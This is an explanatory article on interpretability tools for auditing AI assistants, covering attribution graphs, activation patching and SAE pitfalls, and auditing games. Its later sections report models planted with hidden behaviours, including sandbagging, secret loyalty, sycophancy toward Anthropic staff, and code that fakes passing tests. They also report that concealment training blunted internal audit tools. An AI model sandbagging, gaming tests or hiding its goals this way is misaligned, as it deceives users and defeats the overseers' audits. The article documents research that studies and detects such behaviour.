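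Setting the Texas features to zero was not enough, which suggests they are not the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well past zero, and suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. Their broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. But when they made the same change in the real model and in its local replacement, the two responses were fairly similar one layer later and diverged over the following layers.

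When such a test holds attention fixed, weakening one feature almost automatically changes the next feature along the arrow, because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the arrow. That part of the test can hardly fail, so an auditor learns more by checking later features and, above all, the model's answer.

### What circuit-tracer does for its user

Until May 2025, a newcomer who wanted to draw such a graph would have had to write most of the code. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built in the company's Fellows programme. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The whole computation now takes a few lines:

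```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
prompt = "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is"
graph = attribute(model, prompt)
graph.to_pt("dallas.pt")
```

The second argument, "gemma", selects a set of ready-made transcoders. The library loads them, computes every edge, prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can click on features, rename them and group them. It also performs the interventions. For Gemma 2 2B, all of this runs on the free graphics cards on Google Colab. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB of graphics memory for larger models. On Neuronpedia, the user only has to enter a prompt, and a graph appears within seconds, according to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Visitors had made almost 5,000 graphs there by mid-June 2025.

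Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. The library uses TransformerLens by default. A later option uses nnsight and can in principle load any language model from Hugging Face's Transformers library, but it is slower and still experimental.

Besides the model itself, the method needs a transcoder for every MLP. The *circuit-tracer* package page lists ready-made sets for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, the Qwen3 models up to 14B, gpt-oss-20B and the Gemma 3 models up to 27B, including the instruction-tuned versions. One of the library's demonstrations applies transcoders made for the base Gemma 2 2B to its instruction-tuned version. Like a borrowed SAE, these transcoders can miss what fine-tuning added, which then ends up in the graph's error nodes.

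Training new transcoders requires an institution's computing resources. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100 graphics card takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million.

Transcoders may be partly unnecessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat the model's own neurons after the weakly active neurons were set to zero. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only the strongest neurons for each token, in some versions with small learned corrections, and every version reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. It concludes that many transcoder features are really just neurons. If so, an auditor could trace some models without transcoders. The graph would then take less computation, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier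 to read. Hanna and colleagues listed tracing through neurons among the capabilities their library still lacked.

### Choosing the prompt and the word

The software explains the prediction of one next word, and the user has to decide which. An auditor who suspects favouritism might ask the assistant, "Does this company treat its customers well?" If it replies "The company has a mixed record", the default graph explains why it began with "The". The auditor could instead phrase the question so that the answer begins with "Yes" or "No". Circuit-tracer can then trace the difference between the logits of those two words.

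The prompt also has to be short. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have about a hundred active features per token, and at that rate 75 tokens would reach the library's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. Neuronpedia accepted at most 64 tokens in August 2025. Someone who noticed the favouritism late in a long conversation would first have to reproduce it in a few sentences.

A graph normally contains only active features, which is a serious gap for this kind of audit. If an assistant is biased because it holds back criticism, the features for criticism may be inactive, and the graph will show what produced the praise but not what suppressed the criticism. Lindsey and colleagues met the same problem when they studied why Claude invents facts. The key step was the suppression of "can't answer" features, which they found by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up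 Michael Batkin and focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two. An auditor can compare the company with a competitor in the same way, but has to think of the comparison first.

### Questions that turn on attention

Holding the attention weights fixed also limits the graph, which records what an attention head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to the first word. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before.

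This problem is severe for multiple-choice questions. In one example, the question was when the Second World War ended, and 1945 was option B. The model answered "B", and the graph traced this to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Multiple-choice questions would otherwise be ideal for auditors, because the answer is a single token and the options can include the suspected company. A yes-or-no question avoids the letters, but the answer may still depend on attention in ways that the graph doesn't show.

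OpenMOSS, whose SAE library came up earlier, has extended the method to deal with this. Its complete replacement models also replace the attention layers, using features called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention). *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia displays these features as triangles in the graph. Selecting a triangle shows which pairs of features contributed most to the attention from one word to another, with one feature at each word. The site has an example for the Dallas prompt. When the service launched in April 2026, it worked for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The reader of these graphs has two kinds of feature to interpret.

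### Naming the features and sorting them into groups

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of them with similar roles. The reader groups these into what the tools call supernodes and names each one. The neat diagram with "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" in boxes comes from this manual work rather than from the software.

Hanna and colleagues link to an annotated Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B that shows how much sorting is involved. It keeps 26 nodes, 19 of them in five groups. Six features make up "Texas". Two make up "preposition followed by place name", which is missing from the simple account of the Dallas prompt. The group "capital cities / say a capital city" includes feature 5943 of layer 21. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's older automatic method labelled this feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer method, which also considers the words a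 feature promotes, labelled it "cities". Whoever annotated the graph had to notice that the feature was helping the model to name a capital on this prompt.

Experts also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition because they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. When they had relied on example texts alone, they had made numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded only to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labels to be even less accurate for vaguer topics such as refusal, where nobody can list every case, and praise of a company is surely one of those topics.

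How features are grouped can change the conclusion. Suppose an auditor puts a general politeness feature into the group "praise of this company". The arrow from that group to "Yes" gets thicker, and the diagram seems to show favouritism when it mainly shows politeness. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping by the features' directions and by their connections, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Hanna and colleagues call naming and grouping "highly manual processes". Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can take over this work.

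Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. A beginner can do the same without extra work.

### Does one prompt say anything about the next?

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. By then, several groups had independently rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Their graphs generally made sense, though some components were unreadable and some pieces were missing. The models' behaviours were often less interesting than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were much weaker.

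The joint review compares a graph to an execution trace, the record of a program's steps on one input. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Hanna and colleagues likewise write that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of a task. An auditor who finds that a brand feature led to "Yes" has explained only that answer. To say that the assistant favours the company, they would need to find the same path with other wordings, topics and companies.

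Repeating the trace may not settle it, because different features can do the same job in different traces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them, but none that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the features more specific. So an auditor who sees different "praise" features in two graphs has to judge whether they represent the same mechanism.

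The joint review also warns that transcoders can "shatter" structure that spans many inputs. Other research suggests that language models place numbers along a kind of spiral and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of digits. Each graph may describe its own sum correctly, but the graphs together may give a misleading idea of how the model represents numbers.

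According to the review, error nodes are in many cases too common for anyone to follow the important paths. In one attempt to fix this, researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions improved considerably, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so closer predictions don't necessarily yield a more complete graph.

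### How often is the result satisfying?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They used a 30-million-feature transcoder on their own company's model, and a viewer they had designed themselves, which they say takes time to learn. A newcomer with Gemma 2 2B and a public transcoder will probably succeed less often, except on textbook examples like Dallas.

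The other three quarters are a bigger problem for an auditor than for a scientist. A researcher who wants to learn how models plan rhymes can drop a poem whose graph makes no sense and try another. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant serves a particular company can't choose the questions on which it does so, and a graph that makes no sense is not evidence that the assistant doesn't serve the company.

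The laboratories that did most to develop this kind of research have since made it less of a priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. An attribution graph attempts this on a small scale. Over the past year, the team's priorities "have shifted substantially" towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents.

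Lindsey's reasons include the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and a need to investigate real cases of misconduct. Neither is evidence against attribution graphs, and finding what led a model to a particular action is close to what they were designed for. Development of the open tools has also continued. In April 2026, circuit-tracer added support for a new set of transcoders from researchers at Meta. But the team that invented the method no longer works mainly on its remaining difficulties, such as automatic grouping and combining graphs from many prompts.

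## How does one check that an explanation found with these tools is true?

A feature label or an attribution graph gives an auditor a possible explanation of an assistant's answer. The auditor can test the explanation by changing the part of the model it describes and seeing whether the answer changes. For most such tests, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another.

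Suppose an auditor asks an assistant whether company A treats its customers well, and the logit for "Yes" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "No". When the question is about company B, a competitor, "Yes" is 1.0 lower than "No", so its lead is −1.0. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, or altered. The auditor suspects that the MLP in layer 14 causes the difference and tests this in three runs:

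1. Run the clean prompt and save the MLP's output.
2. Run the altered prompt and note the lead of "Yes".
3. Run the altered prompt again with the saved output in place of the MLP's own, and note the new lead.

If the lead in the third run is 2.0, the patch has restored

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

of the difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, applies this formula to every layer and token in turn. The percentages from such a sweep needn't add up to 100%. A later component has already read what earlier ones wrote, so several components along one path can each restore most of the difference. Some will also matter only for that particular wording, so the auditor should repeat the best results on prompts that played no part in finding them.

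### Choices that change the percentage

TransformerLens and nnsight can run any patch the auditor describes, but the auditor has to choose the altered prompt. A patch can only find parts of the model that treat the original and altered prompts differently. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching "The Colosseum is in" from an Italian translation shows where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. If company A is a famous American firm and company B a small German one, the patch may find the part of the model that tracks fame or nationality. Using several competitors that differ from company A in different ways makes this mistake less likely.

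Some researchers create the altered run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The MLPs around layer 16 stood out clearly with noise but hardly at all with replaced words, and noise gave a peak two to five times higher. In GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head appear to harm performance on a task it normally helps with, probably because the noise disrupted the head itself. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words.

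The choice of metric also matters. The table shows scores for the patch above and a weaker one that brings the lead to −0.2, assuming that "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers.

| Metric | Patch with a lead of 2.0 | Patch with a lead of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "Yes" in logits | 75% | 20% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 90% | 27% |
| Whether "Yes" is the top answer | 100% | 0% |

Someone who looked only at the top answer would conclude that the first component does everything and the second does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most, but it can also produce a false positive. A patch that merely damages the model tends to even out its predictions. If "Yes" and "No" end up equal, the lead is 0 and the formula gives 25%, although the patch carried no information about company A. Checking the two logits separately, and the rest of the output, can expose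 this.

An auditor can also remove a component's output (ablation), but has to put some other value in its place. In the four-number model, the MLP supplied 0.78 of the total "praise" of 1.12. Suppose it supplies 0.30 on average over ordinary texts and 0.60 when the question is about a competitor.

| Replacement for the MLP's output | "Praise" afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (zero ablation) | 0.34 | 0.78 |
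| Its average over many texts (mean ablation) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Its output on the competitor prompt (resample ablation) | 0.94 | 0.18 |

Only 0.18 of the praise is specific to company A, and zero ablation makes the effect look more than four times as large. It can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the replacement value, the metric or the comparison texts, so a reader can't always tell which of these numbers a published result corresponds to.

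### Patching in, patching out and backup components

The first example patched the clean activation into the altered run, which tests whether the component is enough to produce the favourable answer. Patching the competitor's activation into the run about company A tests whether the favourable answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that the two can disagree. Suppose two components are involved in praising company A:

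| How the model produces the praise | Patching one component in | Patching one component out |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both components | Nothing changes | The praise disappears |
| Either component is enough | The praise appears | Nothing changes |

An auditor who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a mechanism altogether.

The second row occurs in practice because some attention heads do little on a task until another head fails, then take over. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, an earlier study found that such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2.0 to the lead of "Yes" might lower the lead by only 0.6, and the auditor would underestimate the head's importance.

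Features have a similar problem. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an assistant's personas, avoids removing single features because an SAE may split one concept across several features, and the model can recover the missing information from other tokens. The study instead steers each feature up and down, and accepts an effect only if it appears both with and without randomness in the wording. An auditor can also remove all the candidate features together.

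### A direction that works by a route the model doesn't use

An auditor may want to patch a single direction, such as "praise", instead of an MLP's whole output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the answer as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number never affects the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output. If one runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks completely successful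 because the output matches the run on 5, but it did not change the third number, which normally carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives some milk to someone, where the correct next word was "Mary". They used an optimisation method to find two directions that seemed to carry the order of the names, one in an MLP and one in the residual stream, then measured how far patching along each one reduced the correct name's lead over the other name.

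| What they patched | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The disconnected part is the part that cannot affect the output. One can test for this illusion by removing that part or by patching the whole component. The MLP direction fails both tests, while the one in the residual stream keeps nearly all its effect. Inside this MLP, 3,072 numbers feed into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the three-number network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. In a real transformer, however, the equivalent change of coordinates would have to mix separate components.

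The risk is greatest when an auditor searches for a direction by optimisation, because a direction trained to make the assistant praise company A may well succeed even in a model that has no loyalty to the company.

### Readable features in a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia research models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, automatic labels for the features these SAEs found scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features, especially in larger models. The scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

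One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. An SAE can find a feature for one word, and the label will correctly name that word even though the network has learned nothing about it. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they responded to only one or a few. An auditor can therefore test a "praise" feature on praise that shares no words with its top examples.

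A poor dictionary can also score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real models but kept some parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

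One of these baselines still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so it wasn't wholly random. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance, and TopK found 43%. Matryoshka was among the three, although it had done best in SynthSAEBench, so the ranking of designs seems to depend on which artificial data is used.

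*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison with random models into a statistical test. The auditor applies the same method to several randomised copies of the model and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 19 copies matches the real model, p is 0.05. The test takes little compute for a probe or a patch but a lot for an SAE, because each copy needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 to train each one.

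### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations may fit a model equally well, even when it has clearly learned something. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical tasks such as XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough to test every possible subnetwork.

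Many different subnetworks reproduced the answers perfectly, and the neurons in a single subnetwork had several consistent interpretations. The team also worked in the reverse order, first proposing two algorithms for XOR and then looking for them in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. In language models, researchers usually accept explanations that fit far less exactly, which allows more competing explanations.

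Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. For some purposes, an explanation may only need to predict the model's behaviour and allow people to change it. An auditor who claims that an assistant favours company A needs more, because "it favours company A" and "it favours any company with good reviews" could both pass every patching test on the same prompts. The auditor can distinguish them by testing a case where they predict different behaviour, such as a competitor whose reviews are just as good, but has to think of the second explanation first.

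Professional researchers have this problem too. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but used methods too different to compare.

### Features that match a concept but do nothing

An SAE feature can point in almost exactly the same direction as a concept and still never activate when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this with SAEs for a small artificial network that represented 22 known concepts. In a well-trained SAE, every concept had a closely matching feature, but two of the 22 features never activated for their concepts. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 nearest features never did. The abstract calls all 17 close matches, but according to the main text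 only one met the usual threshold. In a later rerun, three of the poor SAE's 18 close matches never activated.

The two failures in the good SAE came from pairs of opposites. In the four-number model, "praise" is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the model represents criticism as the exact opposite, (−0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), an SAE may learn a single feature for both. A comparison that ignores the sign will match criticism to this feature perfectly. But on a critical text the feature's reading is negative and the SAE sets it to zero, so removing the feature changes nothing. Adding the feature with a negative strength still makes the model more critical. In all five such pairs across the two SAEs, Bal found that removing the feature had no effect, while steering with it had a strong and specific one.

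As with absorbed features, the control is to count how often the feature activates on texts that contain the concept, before trying any intervention. When Bal applied the method to a public SAE for GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts had an acceptable match, even with a lower threshold, and the feature matched to one of those seven never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

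A probe can also miss a feature's effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that in about a third of the cases it selected from GPT-2 and Gemma models, the feature had a noticeable estimated effect although a probe implied little or none. One cause is that a probe may read different tokens from the ones where the feature acts.

Even a feature that activates reliably may not cause what its label describes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features whose top examples showed the assistant pointing out that it is an AI. Steering them produced a contemplative style in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. The paper therefore tests several steering strengths and measures how varied the vocabulary remains. Some outputs passed the usual checks for broken text even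 though their vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

Any of these interventions gives stronger evidence when compared with a matched control. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) pairs each meaningful feature with an apparently meaningless one from the same layer that is active on the same prompt and writes a vector of almost the same length. Removing the meaningful features typically shifted the next-word probabilities by 0.02 to 0.38 on a standard measure, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls. If removing the "praise" feature reduces the warmth of the answer no more than removing its control does, the feature probably isn't responsible for that warmth.

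### Thirty research projects checked against their code

These controls help only if the code performs them as described. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, ten by human researchers and twenty by AI agents. They built an AI system, MechEvalAgent, that runs a project's code, tries to reproduce its results and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a missing significance test or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

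One failed checklist item was enough to count toward the 90%, and an item failed if any of three runs of MechEvalAgent failed it, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false. Many failures were mundane, such as a missing package or a model that wouldn't load. One human-written project lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open.

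Other problems undermined a project's main claim. In one project, the agents claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. They had run the right control, which showed that removing this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, but they ignored the result.

Three of the paper's authors checked the projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more. The human checks took 2.2 hours on average, which may explain why reviewers seldom do them. When Bai and colleagues stopped MechEvalAgent from running the code, or let it read only the written report, its agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45%. A newcomer should therefore rerun at least the main result before relying on a published feature or circuit.

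### Which checks could a library run by default?

Some software already has part of this advice built in. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library patches out by default and warns that zero ablation creates unnatural activations. Its clean and altered texts come ready-made from the training data, which consists of pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Bal's audit tool accepts SAELens dictionaries and shows, next to every result, how often the feature activated. It won't steer a feature until the user specifies the sign, because Bal once made a mistake with the sign.

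General-purpose libraries could go further, though each check needs something different from the auditor.

| Check | What software could do | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patching in and out, with several metrics | Run every version and flag disagreements | The two prompts, and the answers that would show favouritism |
| Dormant pathway | Remove the disconnected part and patch the whole component | Nothing more |
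| Matched control | Find and remove a comparable feature | A view on how large a difference matters |
| Feature that never activates | Count activations | Texts that contain the concept |
| Randomised model | Repeat the method on random weights | Computing time |
| New prompts | Hold some back until the end | A varied enough set |
| Rival explanations | Test the ones it is given | The rivals, and a case that separates them |

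Not every entry in the right-hand column is interpretability expertise. Someone who has worked in company A's industry may choose a fairer competitor than a machine-learning researcher would, and may know which complaints about the company are justified. Newcomers usually don't know that these choices affect the result. Software could help by not reporting a percentage until the user has tried a second competitor.

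Automatic checks could also make a wrong explanation more convincing. Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of using interpretability for safety. For example, if an auditor compared company A only with small, obscure competitors, the explanation could pass every automatic check in the table even though the auditor had actually found the part of the model that responds to fame.

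## Do the tools lead investigators to a hidden behaviour?

All of those checks start from an existing explanation. An auditor who only suspects that an assistant has a hidden behaviour has to find an explanation first. Researchers use auditing games to test whether people can do this. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team, which isn't told what the behaviour is, tries to find it.

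Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues introduced the auditing game in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in its training rewards and hid that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger note that SAE-based methods could recover it, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly accused one.

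### A game with innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) closed that gap in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model that sandbags does worse on a test than it could. Three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One of the sandbaggers and two of the other three models also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, so investigators couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging.

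A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours, about one working week for four. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception on the models' activations. They could also compare each model with a smaller one they knew to be harmless.

The team judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models of sandbagging, each with more than 90% confidence, and named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. The probes had correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model and would have improved the team's judgements somewhat. But the models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

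The team then had a further 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden ability and exposed the sandbagger they had wanted to deploy. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team ran out of time to try it on every model and test. They ended with two correct judgements out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin. They tried SAEs only after learning which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues thought SAEs showed promise but found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result.

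One team and five models are too few to establish a reliable success rate. But these investigators had prepared most of their methods in advance, and harmless quirks, which are common in ordinary assistants, still misled them.

### 56 models and an AI investigator

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that Anthropic's agents uncovered hidden goals in tests. AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to admit to the behaviour.

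The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models and now well behind the best. In each of 13 set-ups, it could chat with the target model and had at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the guesses captured the hidden behaviour. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

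| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, from many prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages, from many prompts | 53.2% |
| The target continues replies begun for it, from many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated questioning program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the target model in unusual situations rather than reading its activations. A model that has learned not to mention something as an assistant may still mention it when continuing a document or writing the user's side of a conversation. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try this without an interpretability library. But the variety of prompts mattered. In these three set-ups, a second AI model wrote up to 100 prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same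 techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

The internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. The table compares their average success with that of chat alone.

| Behaviour planted through | Training not to admit it | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
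| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any of the four types. On the hardest type (last row), the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools, counting all kinds, than with chat alone, and no tool added more than 2.1 points.

The stronger concealment training targeted what the models said, but it also removed the advantage of the internal tools. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that such tools would be hard to fool. One possible reason is that the agent usually had to confirm its leads by chatting with the target, which the training had made harder. In the discussion of *AuditBench* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader called the result a "meaningful negative update" on using such tools for audits. Another agreed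 about current methods but thought that much better ones might exist. Barez and colleagues are also unsure whether today's methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

The SAE set-up was also more limited than what SAELens or Neuronpedia offers. The agent couldn't choose which text to run through the dictionary, and received only one list of features from 50 fixed prompts. Many of these were questions to the model about secrets or hidden goals, so a feature for a particular company would be unlikely to activate on them. With either tool, someone with a specific suspicion can run the dictionary on questions about that company. The dictionary was also made for the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for whatever the extra training added.

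### When SAE features helped, and when they didn't

One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool returned features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent followed these up by asking the model about AI policy until it noticed a bias against regulation that applied only to AI.

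Other tools did better on this model. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and raw text and ready-made reply openings led to 15 each. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools, including the filter that shortened the list of SAE features, on this model and 11 others. The eight successes may therefore overstate how well SAEs would do on a new model.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected, and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE list included a directly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. To find it, they would have had to set the model an impossible problem and read its code closely.

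Anyone can ask a model for its opinion on "AI regulation". The programming feature identifies a situation in which the model misbehaves, but not what the model does there. A feature for a company's name would be more like the programming feature. It could lead an auditor to ask about the company, but not necessarily to compare the model's answers to a customer, a journalist and a competitor.

### Loyalty and self-promotion

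Two of the 14 behaviours resemble what the owner of a downloaded assistant might suspect. In Self Promotion, the model subtly promotes itself, for example when it summarises information. In Secret Loyalty, it slightly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 summary that ordinary conversation readily reveals self-promotion because it appears in nearly every response. Chat often failed to reveal the secret loyalty. Ordinary conversation may therefore be enough for a user who suspects general favouritism, but a loyalty confined to a few topics is much harder to find.

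A model with the behaviour called Contextual Optimism gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped, probably because the fixed prompts didn't come from anyone at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

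Someone who has downloaded an assistant could copy this approach by having the model write a few hundred opening user messages and counting how often each company, country and profession appears. Giving a related model the same task would show which of these are common anyway.

### Why good evidence went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They gave the tool's output to an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked the judge whether the output would help somebody discover it. Some tools did well on this test but did not make the agent more successful, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

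Part of the gap arose because agents didn't make full use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never used it. When agents could choose the opening words of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The human team in the sandbagging game also largely set aside its probes.

Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models produce false confessions, which the agents then pursued. On the models that were easiest to audit, the summaries lowered the agent's score by 5 points and steering lowered it by 11.

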